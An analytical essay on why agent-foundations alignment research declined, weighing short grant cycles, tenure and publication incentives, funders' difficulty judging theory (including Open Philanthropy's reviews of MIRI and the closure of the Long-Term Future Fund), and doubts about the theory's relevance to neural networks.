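Researchers who want to work on agent foundations and don't have a job at Resolution usually depend on grants that cover about a year of pay, and often less. If the first of the three explanations is right, these short grants and publication-based academic hiring steer people away from problems that take many years. They could do so even if researchers and funders all agreed that those problems were the important ones.

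### How renewal favours quick problems

Suppose a researcher has a 15% chance each year of getting a result she can show to a funder. If she needs a new grant every year, and the funder renews only after a year with a result, she must get a result three years in a row to be funded for a fourth. The chance of that is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. With a single five-year grant, her chance of getting at least one result is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. With yearly renewal, it is only 15%, because her funding ends if she has no result in the first year.

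Now suppose a colleague picks a quicker problem, such as measuring how existing models behave, with an 80% chance of a result each year. Under the strict yearly rule, the colleague has a 51% chance of reaching a fourth year, about 150 times hers. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out before choosing a topic. The chance of reaching a fourth year depends on both the length of the grants and how forgiving the funder is:

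| Funding rule | Long problem (15% a year) | Quick problem (80% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One-year grants; funder renews only after a result | 0.3% | 51% |
| One-year grants; funder also renews half of those without a result | 19% | 73% |
| Two-year grants; funder renews only after a result | 28% | 96% |
| Three-year grants; funder renews only after a result | 39% | 99% |
| One five-year grant | 100% | 100% |

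A little tolerance therefore helps the long problem a great deal, though the quick one stays well ahead under every rule except the last.

In the model, each researcher has one project and one funder. Real researchers can keep an easier project going to satisfy the funder, as researchers at FHI did in its early years, but that takes time from the harder one. The model also gives a project the same chance of a result every year, whatever happened before. This makes yearly grants look better than they are if the early years of a project rarely produce anything. Under a strict yearly rule, Garrabrant would have lost his funding before he had even a partial solution to logical uncertainty.

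### Do longer grants lead to riskier research?

The best-known evidence comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with those of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI, a private funder, tolerates early failure, and its grants were larger and longer and came with fewer conditions. Its scientists produced more highly cited papers but also more that had little impact, and they changed direction more often, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

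It is less clear that the length of the grants was responsible. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that HHMI chooses its scientists differently and doesn't ask them for preliminary findings or early results. All the scientists in the comparison were also very successful already.

Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of grant length in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine an unexpected grant, and randomly varied its length from two to ten years and its size from $100,000 to $2 million. From five options, each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would allow. With longer grants, fewer professors chose to work faster, but on average no more of them chose riskier projects. Only professors with tenure, a permanent post, became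 more willing to take risks. Doubling the grant's length raised their interest in riskier projects by about seven percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure.

Even the effects Myers and Tham found were small. If a funder changed its grants by 15% to 30%, a realistic amount, the share of professors choosing a given strategy would move by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a nearly $800,000 grant to have it last a year longer.

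This is the strongest evidence against blaming short grants. It is based on hypothetical money, and only 3% of the people Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, although those who did were similar to other professors in funding and publications. The bigger difficulty in applying it to alignment is that professors already have salaries. Grants paid for about $25,000 of the respondents' average pay of $157,000. The result for tenured professors suggests that people take more risks when their income is safe, but an independent alignment researcher may live entirely on a grant, so her income is safe only until the grant ends.

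Scientists often say that funders' rules hold them back. In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, 78% said they would have changed their research significantly without funders' demands, and some would have chosen more ambitious programmes. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites this survey and examines one of those demands, renewal, in 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard grant between 1980 and 2015. It measures risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and whether their papers tended to be either great successes or failures.

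On every measure, the riskiest tenth of projects won renewal less often than the safest tenth. The gap was widest for research that displaced earlier work instead of building on it, where the figures imply renewal rates of about 34% for the riskiest projects and 45% for the safest. If the same rates applied to three renewals in a row, a risky project would have a 4% chance of winning all three, and a safe one 9%. This penalty is much milder than the strict rule in the model, but it works in the same direction. A revised abstract of Azoulay and Greenblatt reports that the penalty is larger for new investigators.

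The researchers had no data on failed applications, so some of the scientists with risky projects may not have applied for more money. They also accept that funders may sometimes be right to stop paying for such projects. Novel work, which they measured separately from risky work, won renewal more often than other work. An unusual topic may therefore be less of a handicap than an uncertain outcome, though a long conceptual problem tends to have both.

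Long funding commitments also leave less money for other researchers. In 2025 the US administration required the NIH to pay for multi-year grants up front. The number of researchers who won the standard grant fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from an association of nursing leaders. The NIH's leaders thought the rule had probably contributed to the fall in awards to early-career researchers, because it left less money for new grants. A small alignment fund that promised five years of pay at once would have the same problem.

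### Publication records and tenure

A researcher at a university also has to satisfy hiring and promotion committees, which often look at recent papers and their citation counts. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether such measures are fair to unusual work. They took 1,056,936 papers from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11% of the papers were novel by this measure, and they called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

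Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than ordinary ones of being among the most cited 1% in their field. In the first three years, however, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be in the top 1%, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Novel papers also appeared in less prestigious journals, and many of their readers were in other disciplines. A committee that looks at three years of citations would therefore tend to undervalue them.

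An unusual set of references is only a rough sign of original thinking. The study could only include finished papers, so it leaves out the years before a paper exists, which are the main difficulty for a researcher on a long problem. If a theory takes three years to develop and another four to gain readers, the researcher will face several decisions about jobs before citations can help.

Tenure should relieve this pressure, and professors do change their research after they get it. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 American academics for five years before and after tenure (*Tenure and Research Trajectories*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). The academics' output rose steeply and peaked just before the tenure decision. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and their papers became more novel by the standards of science as a whole. Almost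 all also continued with an old topic, so few people used their new security to start again completely.

Of the disciplines in the study, mathematics is the closest to agent foundations. Mathematicians published less after tenure, as did economists and sociologists, whereas output in laboratory sciences stayed high. Those who published less may have moved to harder problems or worked less, and we can't tell which from a count of papers. The study left out the humanities, so it doesn't show whether philosophers like those at GPI behave the same way.

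Not all the results favour job security. Academics tended to write their most cited paper before tenure, and the share of their papers in the most cited 5% fell afterwards. Pressure may bring out some people's best work. Part of the fall could also come from the slow recognition that Wang and colleagues found, since later papers had less time to be cited. The findings are correlational. Output changed sharply at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues found no such change among people from similar doctoral programmes who went to Europe or to government laboratories. But novelty rose with no obvious break, so its rise could reflect experience as much as job security.

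More direct evidence that people adjust their research to win the next grant comes from the European Research Council, which funds academics across Europe. In a 2025 study that Franzoni and Veugelers describe, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan followed junior applicants whom the council had rejected in the final stage but who could apply again. These applicants later published less work that was highly novel than the winners did, partly because they cut back on such work. The researchers interpreted this as preparation for applying again with a safer topic.

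Such habits may last. Franzoni and Veugelers also report research showing that doctoral students pick up their supervisors' attitudes to risk and still hold them ten years after finishing. Students who worked on grant-funded projects were less likely to take risks.

Young academics sometimes plan to build a conventional record first and turn to the difficult problem once they have tenure. In Tripodi and colleagues' sample, some people got tenure as early as six years after their doctorate and others as late as fourteen. In 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. A young academic who agreed would expect to have little or no time left for the problem after getting tenure, so tenure would mainly help alignment researchers who already have it.

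### Grants and fellowships in alignment

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to EA Funds, the organisation that ran it. The average grant was a little over $42,000. Not all of this money paid for research, but the grants that did were often short. The fund's report *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for Adam Shimi to do a year of independent alignment research. At that rate, the average grant would last about eight months. A later report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) includes $40,000 for Logan Smith to spend six months on language-model tools for alignment research.

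Programmes for newcomers can be shorter still. In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, which then paired promising researchers with mentors for eight weeks (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). AFFINE's organisers complain that most programmes in the field require participants to produce work within months. They argue that in an unsettled field participants can do this reliably only by adopting somebody else's framing of the problem too early, and that this steers some people who could have done useful foundational work towards easier and less important problems.

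AFFINE stands to gain from this diagnosis, since it wants donors to fund an alternative. But its participants were reluctant to believe that nobody would judge them on their output, which suggests they were used to being judged that way in other programmes.

Alexander Turner's career shows how a researcher can live on short grants for years. The fund gave Turner grants in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, three of them for about $30,000 each, and then approved $220,000 for a full year. The first grant supported work towards a thesis on corrigibility and "mild optimization", the idea of an AI that does not pursue its goal to extremes. By 2023, his topics included the inner workings of trained networks and "steering vectors", a way to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity.

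This was a move from theory towards experiment, but the fund does not seem to have caused it. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the largest grant, had doubts about most of Turner's research directions but supported him anyway, because Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka thought academic conventions had done harm, however. Turner had used a very formal style to present his theorems on why AI systems might seek power, and readers took the theorems to prove more than they did. Turner seemed to regret this too. Habryka had often noticed the same problem in papers meant to make the field look legitimate.

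Longer grants for theory were possible. The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, with MIRI paying the other half. It had made a similar grant in late 2020. Habryka knew little about the technical work and relied partly on references. This decision looks more like the forgiving rules in the table than the strict one.

Even a forgiving funder can run short of money. In late 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards because less funding was available. By the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023, it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it still considered good enough to make. A researcher on a one-year stipend could therefore lose the next one for reasons unrelated to the research, whereas someone with three years of funding already secured could have waited for conditions to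 improve.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders now make similar grants and that they themselves had other valuable work to do. They moved most live applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform with funding rounds planned about every three months. The first round was expected to give away $15–25 million. EA Funds also set up a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000.

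EA Funds describes the successor fund as "tolerant of failure" and expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. It also promises quick decisions, because applicants who wait too long for money may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. Both policies should make it easier to begin a long project. But the fund is for early-stage work, so a theorist in the fourth year of work on the same problem will need another funder.

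Job prospects are another reason to choose a topic that suits a short grant. The Long-Term Future Fund believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers it had supported to work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Those grants worked as short grants should, but between the end of MIRI's team and the founding of Resolution, no employer of comparable size was looking to hire someone who had spent six months on the theory of agents.

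Alignment researchers who say they gave up a long problem to stay employable are harder to find. The clearest complaint is the one from FHI's early years, that chasing academic grants meant doing less relevant research. People who never started on a long problem because of the funding would be even harder to identify.

### When is a deadline useful?

Regular reviews also stop projects that are going nowhere, and the renewal model supports them fairly well. Suppose a funder can pay for 50 years of one person's work. Half of all projects will never produce anything, and the other half have a 15% chance of a result each year. She can expect 3.75 results whether she supports ten people for five years each or fifty people for one year each. But if she supports fifty, after one year she will know of several projects that can produce results, and she can put the next year's money into those.

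Long grants do better than short grants to many different people only if later years of work build on earlier ones, or if there are too few good people to fund. Both are probably true of agent foundations. Logical induction grew out of two partial solutions, and a new person each year would first have had to learn what was wrong with them. The field also has a few dozen researchers at most, so a funder cannot replace one unsuccessful theorist with five others.

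Under staged funding, projects get more money as they pass each review. Franzoni and Veugelers think this suits projects that can start small, run quick tests or meet clear interim goals. Conceptual research can start small, since it needs little more than a salary, but it has few quick tests and few reliable interim goals.

The history of agent foundations only partly supports the idea that short grants and academic careers caused its decline. Researchers did much of the early work, including logical induction, at MIRI, where they had salaries and did not have to publish. If the idea were right, long projects should have succeeded there. But MIRI's engineering programme and agent foundations team both ended despite these conditions, and Demski lost research time to grant applications largely because the team had ended.

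Short funding better explains what happened to newcomers. Many of them had a programme lasting a few weeks, then a grant of six or twelve months, and most of the secure jobs were in experimental work. Those conditions could explain why so little of the field's growth was in agent foundations. But newcomers may instead have found experiments more interesting or more likely to help. Separating these causes would require comparing these newcomers with similar ones who had several years of guaranteed pay. Franzoni and Veugelers list long-term grants to individual researchers among the reforms that still need systematic evaluation, even in ordinary science.

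## Do funders turn down work whose progress they cannot judge?

Grant length matters only to researchers who get a grant. A funder considering a theorist cannot see how hard the theorist works or whether the work is making progress. She has to rely on signals such as publications, the opinions of outside experts, or the applicant's reputation. If these are poor guides to conceptual research, she may turn down good work because she can't tell that it is good.

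### What a funder can see

A theorist may publish nothing for years, as happened during much of the work on logical induction, and one who publishes steadily may just be solving easier problems. Outside experts can check a proof, but few know enough about alignment to judge whether the theorem matters, and many of those who do are friends or former colleagues of the applicant. A funder who relies on reputation avoids both problems but favours people she already knows. Respected researchers can also spend years on work that fails, as MIRI's leaders did with the programme they began in 2017.

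Other fields have a similar problem. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to know how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset and no agreed measure of success, so the first year might go into making the research possible. A rival proposes to study an English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. In agent foundations, the preparation can take much longer than a year.

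A funder can still reasonably ask for visible progress. Suppose 100 theorists apply for money and 20 of them have a fruitful approach. Ten of those 20 have something to show, but so do eight of the other 80, since people can write papers about a hopeless approach. A funder who supports only applicants with something to show will make 18 grants, 10 of them to fruitful projects. If she chose 18 applicants at random, she could expect only three or four fruitful projects. Her rule excludes ten good theorists, but it is a good rule if she can afford only 18 grants. If she can afford 60, she should also fund applicants with nothing to show, about one in eight of whom has a fruitful approach, unless bad grants do harm beyond wasting money.

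### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so they asked MIRI for five recent results it thought noteworthy. They asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because they wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. All five results were in agent foundations.

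Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers, and so did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Together, the five results looked like what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Most of the advisers also doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method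 behind today's models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy therefore objected both that progress was slow and that the research was not very relevant. Only the first objection is about progress that funders can judge. If the advisers were right about the second objection, proving more theorems would not have helped. But Open Philanthropy called its view of the relevance "particularly tentative", and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

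Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, their disappointment was very weak evidence about its progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to having experts read the papers. MIRI (2016) replied that most of the criticisms were reasonable. It suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone.

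The outside academics never saw logical induction, the result MIRI thought was its best. Nobody had written it up yet, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Dewey, who then reviewed it. MIRI announced the result publicly six days after publishing its reply to the reviews.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. Its staff thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would signal their attitude accurately. They gave money partly because they did not fully trust their own verdict, as so few people were qualified to assess the work, and because other funders were unlikely to pay for it. They also thought that MIRI brought new people and unusual ideas into the field, and that it had explained early on why it is hard to give an AI the right values. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff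 for the time they had spent on the review.

The staff expected to reconsider the grant in two years. To renew it, they would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the relevance of agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer research on machine learning, or some other new benefit. With the first condition, the staff were plainly demanding progress they could judge.

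### One favourable review

In 2017, before two years had passed, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the change largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher it did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had previously found no one comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

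One such review should count for less if the funder went looking for an enthusiastic reviewer. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the research is extremely valuable, and that a reviewer of this kind would be enthusiastic about valuable research 30% of the time and about worthless research 5% of the time. One enthusiastic review then raises the chance to 24%. But if she asks ten reviewers and would act on enthusiasm from any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will like even worthless research. Learning only that at least one of them was enthusiastic raises the chance from 5% to 11%.

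Even 11% may justify a grant if success would be valuable enough. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was willing to fund about half of MIRI's budget on that basis.

The later awards are even harder to reconcile with the idea that funders reject work they can't judge. Open Philanthropy made the largest of them in 2020, when MIRI was keeping most of its research private and had just reported disappointing results. MIRI received far more money than in 2016, even though outsiders had less to judge.

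### What theory does the funder invite now?

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research. It listed 21 topics and marked eight as favourites. For three others, it set a high bar and encouraged applicants to choose something else if they could. Two of the three were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The staff acknowledged that the whole list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew.

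A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains what applicants in each area should offer. The theoretical topics differ a good deal:

| Topic | Priority | Check or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour from a network's internal activity | Favourite | Ideally, compare the estimates with brute-force sampling |
| Why training leads networks to generalise as they do | Ordinary | Verify that real networks don't commonly violate the theory |
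| The nature of agency and intelligence | High bar | Strong record in philosophically difficult work; preferably some link to experiments |
| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | High bar | Strong record in a field with little feedback; a case that the main problems are tractable |

Open Philanthropy was most interested in theory that someone could test against an existing network. It set a high bar for research into agency because the topic's intellectual appeal had historically been out of proportion to its tractability, and because "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The second reason is direct evidence that funders hesitate over work they can't judge. But Open Philanthropy gave the same two reasons for its high bar on engineering work on new, more transparent language model designs, so its caution was not limited to theory.

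The call did offer planning grants of three or six months to applicants whose new approach to superintelligence wasn't ready for a full proposal. They could use the time to write one, consult advisers and look for co-founders. Such a grant pays for some of the preparation that Trattner and LaRosa worry about, though a theorist may need years.

Since then Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving and put more emphasis on starting organisations. Its 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, invites founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution in six weeks, which shows how differently a funder can act when it trusts the applicants. In 2016 Dewey's 100 hours were only part of the work behind a $500,000 grant.

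The two applicants were very different. Geoffrey Irving was already prominent in the field, and most of Resolution's approaches were close to existing machine learning. Once Irving and his colleagues had the money, they could hire Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat on their own judgement, so Coefficient Giving did not need to assess each theorist's work itself. This helps theorists whom Resolution's directors already respect, but not those they have never heard of.

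### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which announced in August 2026 that it would close, was the most accessible funder for many independent researchers. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, said that grantmakers seldom understand an area deeply without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard for them to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook or regard as "low status". Parikh thought full-time grantmaking made the problem worse because it leaves little time for research or for building an organisation.

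The fund had therefore relied mainly on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded. This may be why Oliver Habryka could support Alexander Turner despite doubting most of his research directions. But several of these grantmakers came to think their other jobs were more valuable than making grants.

Parikh's other complaint was about the legal constraints on a charity. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and most of its grants suited that structure well. But Parikh was often most excited about grants that suited it less well, such as those to individuals, to companies, or for work close to politics. These took a disproportionate amount of time and put the charity at legal or reputational risk. Over time Parikh began to rule out some possibilities with these constraints in mind. An independent theorist applies as an individual,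 with no organisation to receive the money, so a funder may find her application troublesome even if he thinks the research is excellent.

The managers had about $3.7 million left. They decided to give three-quarters of it to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the new Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will accept applications from anyone at any time, in the hope of finding projects that no funder would have thought to request. It has a full-time head and is hiring more staff, which should make it faster. But Parikh, who will advise the fund, thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop the deep understanding that unusual ideas require.

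Lightcone Commons instead has evaluators rank projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each of them. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and uses a method that Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one donor is giving $6 million and another $2 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000.

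This could help agent foundations, because a project does not need general approval. A donor who follows only one specialist in the theory of agents will fund what that specialist likes, even if every other evaluator ranks it last. The donor has to choose the specialist well, but doesn't have to understand the research. In a discussion of the closure, one commenter pointed out that the field is so small that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people recommending them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognises it.

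### Does the money go to easier problems?

AFFINE's organisers believe that status and funding both favour legible work. Braun (2026) similarly wrote in May, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, that job and funding incentives work against ambition. Braun thanked the researchers who had taken risks on ambitious directions that did not work out, or had not yet.

John Wentworth put more of the responsibility on the researchers. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (December 2024), he compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers can't find a way to start on the hardest problems, so they turn to easier ones and persuade themselves that these matter. People who work on easier problems also have more results to show, so their ideas spread and the field shifts toward those problems.

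Researchers could leave confusing problems for more familiar work even if every funder were patient. Johannes Mayer's students did so without having to satisfy a grant committee. If Wentworth is right, changing how funders judge applications would bring back only some of the missing research.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Braun with a different objection. Shlegeris was glad that people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but thought that trying to understand networks' internal workings had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because it took talented people away from other things. Shlegeris also thought the area's air of ambition had probably made the research worse. Shlegeris may be wrong about its value, but it was one of the field's most popular areas, which shows that an ambitious goal does not by itself deter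 people. Researchers in that area could at least publish findings about real networks along the way, which theorists of agency usually can't.

Funders' decisions give mixed support to these complaints. UK AISI's criteria for the Alignment Project favour well-defined problems but also include innovation. Open Philanthropy refused MIRI the larger grant in 2016 and discouraged applications about agency in 2025. AFFINE found a donor for its seminar but not for its longer fellowship. Funders rarely publish the proposals they reject, so nobody can say how often they turned down a project because its progress was hard to judge.

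Approvals are easier to find than refusals. Open Philanthropy made four awards to MIRI. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, lists projects by Timaeus, Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL and Alex Altair's Dovetail under its programme *Mathematics for Safe AI*. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Habryka recommended Kosoy's stipend while knowing little about the technical work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended part of its 2025 money for such theory, including some for Wentworth. That share was about as large as the share of technical researchers who did conceptual work, even on the widest definition of such work. Because the fund also supports non-technical work, theory's share of its technical funding was higher still, so Tallinn, at least, does not seem to neglect theory in his funding.

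Funders do pay for theory they cannot judge, usually because they trust the theorist or someone who recommends them. This is bad for newcomers. Kosoy and Wentworth had years of public writing and well-placed people who knew their work. Someone in the second year of a first project may have neither, and a funder who asks them for visible progress may well be refusing them in effect.

### Is money or judgement in short supply?

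In late 2022 and 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund turned down projects it considered good because it did not have enough money. Funding conditions are very different now. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public in November. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

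Some funders are already spending faster because they expect this money. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gave this expectation as a reason for Coefficient Giving's new commitments to global health. GiveWell bases its recommendations on unusually careful evidence, so the commitments are going to some of the causes in philanthropy whose progress is easiest to judge. They come from a separate programme and take nothing from AI research, but they show where funders can spend large sums quickly without much new judgement.

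The windfall could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit old and new donors at once.

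For now, though, money is not the main obstacle for a field this small. Employing forty theorists at Garrabrant's 2023 pay would cost about $8.3 million a year, or 0.02% of the sum Berger expects. At that price, a strict rule about visible progress is much harder to justify than it was for a funder who could afford only 18 grants.

Funders disagree about what is scarce instead. EA Funds says there are too few organisations that can hire people and run projects, so its new fund is meant to help founders start them. Parikh thinks there is a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them quickly, and that more hours of evaluation wouldn't meet that need.

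A donor can also run short of time to consider grants before it runs short of money. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, and Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants that would take up much of the foundation's limited time. Good Ventures had excluded research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. By October 2025 it was open to funding that research again, and to considering some work on humanity's long-term future, the kind of question FHI used to study. A theorist working in an excluded area would have had to find another donor, however much money Good Ventures had.

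## Did the work stop looking promising?

Some of the people who gave up on agent foundations had done the research or studied it closely, so the difficulty of judging it can't be the whole explanation. They gave three main reasons. A theory that takes decades to develop cannot help if powerful AI arrives within years. A theory of idealised agents may not describe the neural networks that companies build. And the central problems remain unsolved after more than ten years of work.

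### Is there enough time?

MIRI's leaders gave lack of time as their public reason for letting their team go. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares explains why hiring more people would not solve this. Researchers can do some work in parallel, but other work has to be done one step at a time, and he thinks alignment is short of time for the second kind. Logical induction fits his description because it grew out of two earlier partial solutions, and ten extra colleagues might not have helped Garrabrant reach it much sooner.

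Soares was arguing against speeding up AI because that leaves fewer years for this slow work. The same reasoning counts against starting the work if nobody can slow AI down.

Expecting powerful AI soon makes a slow theory less valuable, but not worthless. If a researcher gives a 20% chance to powerful AI being more than twenty years away, a theory that takes twenty years keeps a fifth of the value it would have with unlimited time. An experiment that produces results in two years keeps nearly all of its value, so the theory would have to be about five times as useful to compete. Defenders of mathematical safety research think it might be. In their view, success with the first powerful systems will only give researchers time to prepare for stronger ones, on which today's methods may fail. A pause in AI development would also provide time for this work, but someone would still have to do it.

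The newer reply is that AI will soon speed up research. If a model can do in a month what takes a theorist years, it becomes more valuable to have a precise question ready for it. Resolution has bet on theory partly for this reason. Automated research will produce a lot of work that only looks like progress, and Resolution's founders think proofs filter out such work far better than experiments do. But they are not confident that automation will work in time.

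### Do idealised agents describe neural networks?

Daniel Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, set out his doubts about the field in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Highly reliable agent design covers much of agent foundations, and its goal is a complete, principled description of how an agent should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside. The argument for it that Dewey found most convincing starts from the concern that people may be unable to correct a very capable AI once it is running. Designers who don't know how it ought to reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should first work out what good reasoning is.

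Dewey agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about any advanced AI if they had no account of what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply that account. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired them, but it did not seem to apply to real systems.

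He put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. Taking into account that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, he gave it a 20% chance of being a significant help. He then halved that to 10% because training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve looked more promising. This final estimate assumed that the theory would reach maturity.

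Much of the 25% depended on advanced AI turning out very different from the systems of 2017. Suppose Dewey thought this was 30% likely, and gave the theory a 50% chance of applying if it happened and a 14% chance if it didn't, for an overall estimate of about 25%. Developers have since kept to neural networks, so on these assumptions his estimate should now be 14%.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas Dewey drew on, had expected this. He had co-written several papers in agent foundations before he turned to what he called prosaic AGI, which is AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes the change in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) and thinks Christiano's prediction came true. But he thinks both Christiano and MIRI assumed that understanding intelligence was mainly useful for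 building a safe AI from scratch. Ngo hopes to apply that understanding to neural networks that engineers have built without knowing how they work. That would make the theory relevant again, but only if it applies to trained networks, and Dewey had found no precedent for that.

Soares replied to Dewey that basic theory helps with many kinds of failure at once. MIRI had studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to cope with it, not to prevent one particular accident. He compared early mistakes in AI design to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a choice made in the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

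In the same discussion, Christiano said he expected many of the difficulties in his own approach to come up in MIRI's, since logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If he is right, the theory is less remote from real systems than it looks. But researchers could then study the shared problems in those systems, where they can also run tests.

Alex Altair defends the lack of experiments in agent foundations by arguing that the field is neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. Mathematicians can choose axioms without asking whether they describe anything real, but Altair's axioms have to describe real agents. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair says people already know the laws behind AI, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out what will follow from them.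 He thinks researchers have enough information but haven't yet understood it. His model is computer science, where Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments, and much of the theory of quantum computing came before any quantum computer.

The critic who had objected to Altair's neglect of existing models also doubted this comparison, because computation may be easier to capture in a neat theory than most things people understand intuitively. The critic also asked how far real systems behave like agents at all, which theory alone can't answer. Altair could accept this and keep most of his programme. Theorists would work out what follows if a system is an agent, and other people would measure how closely trained models fit that description. At present, few people are trying to connect the theory with the measurements.

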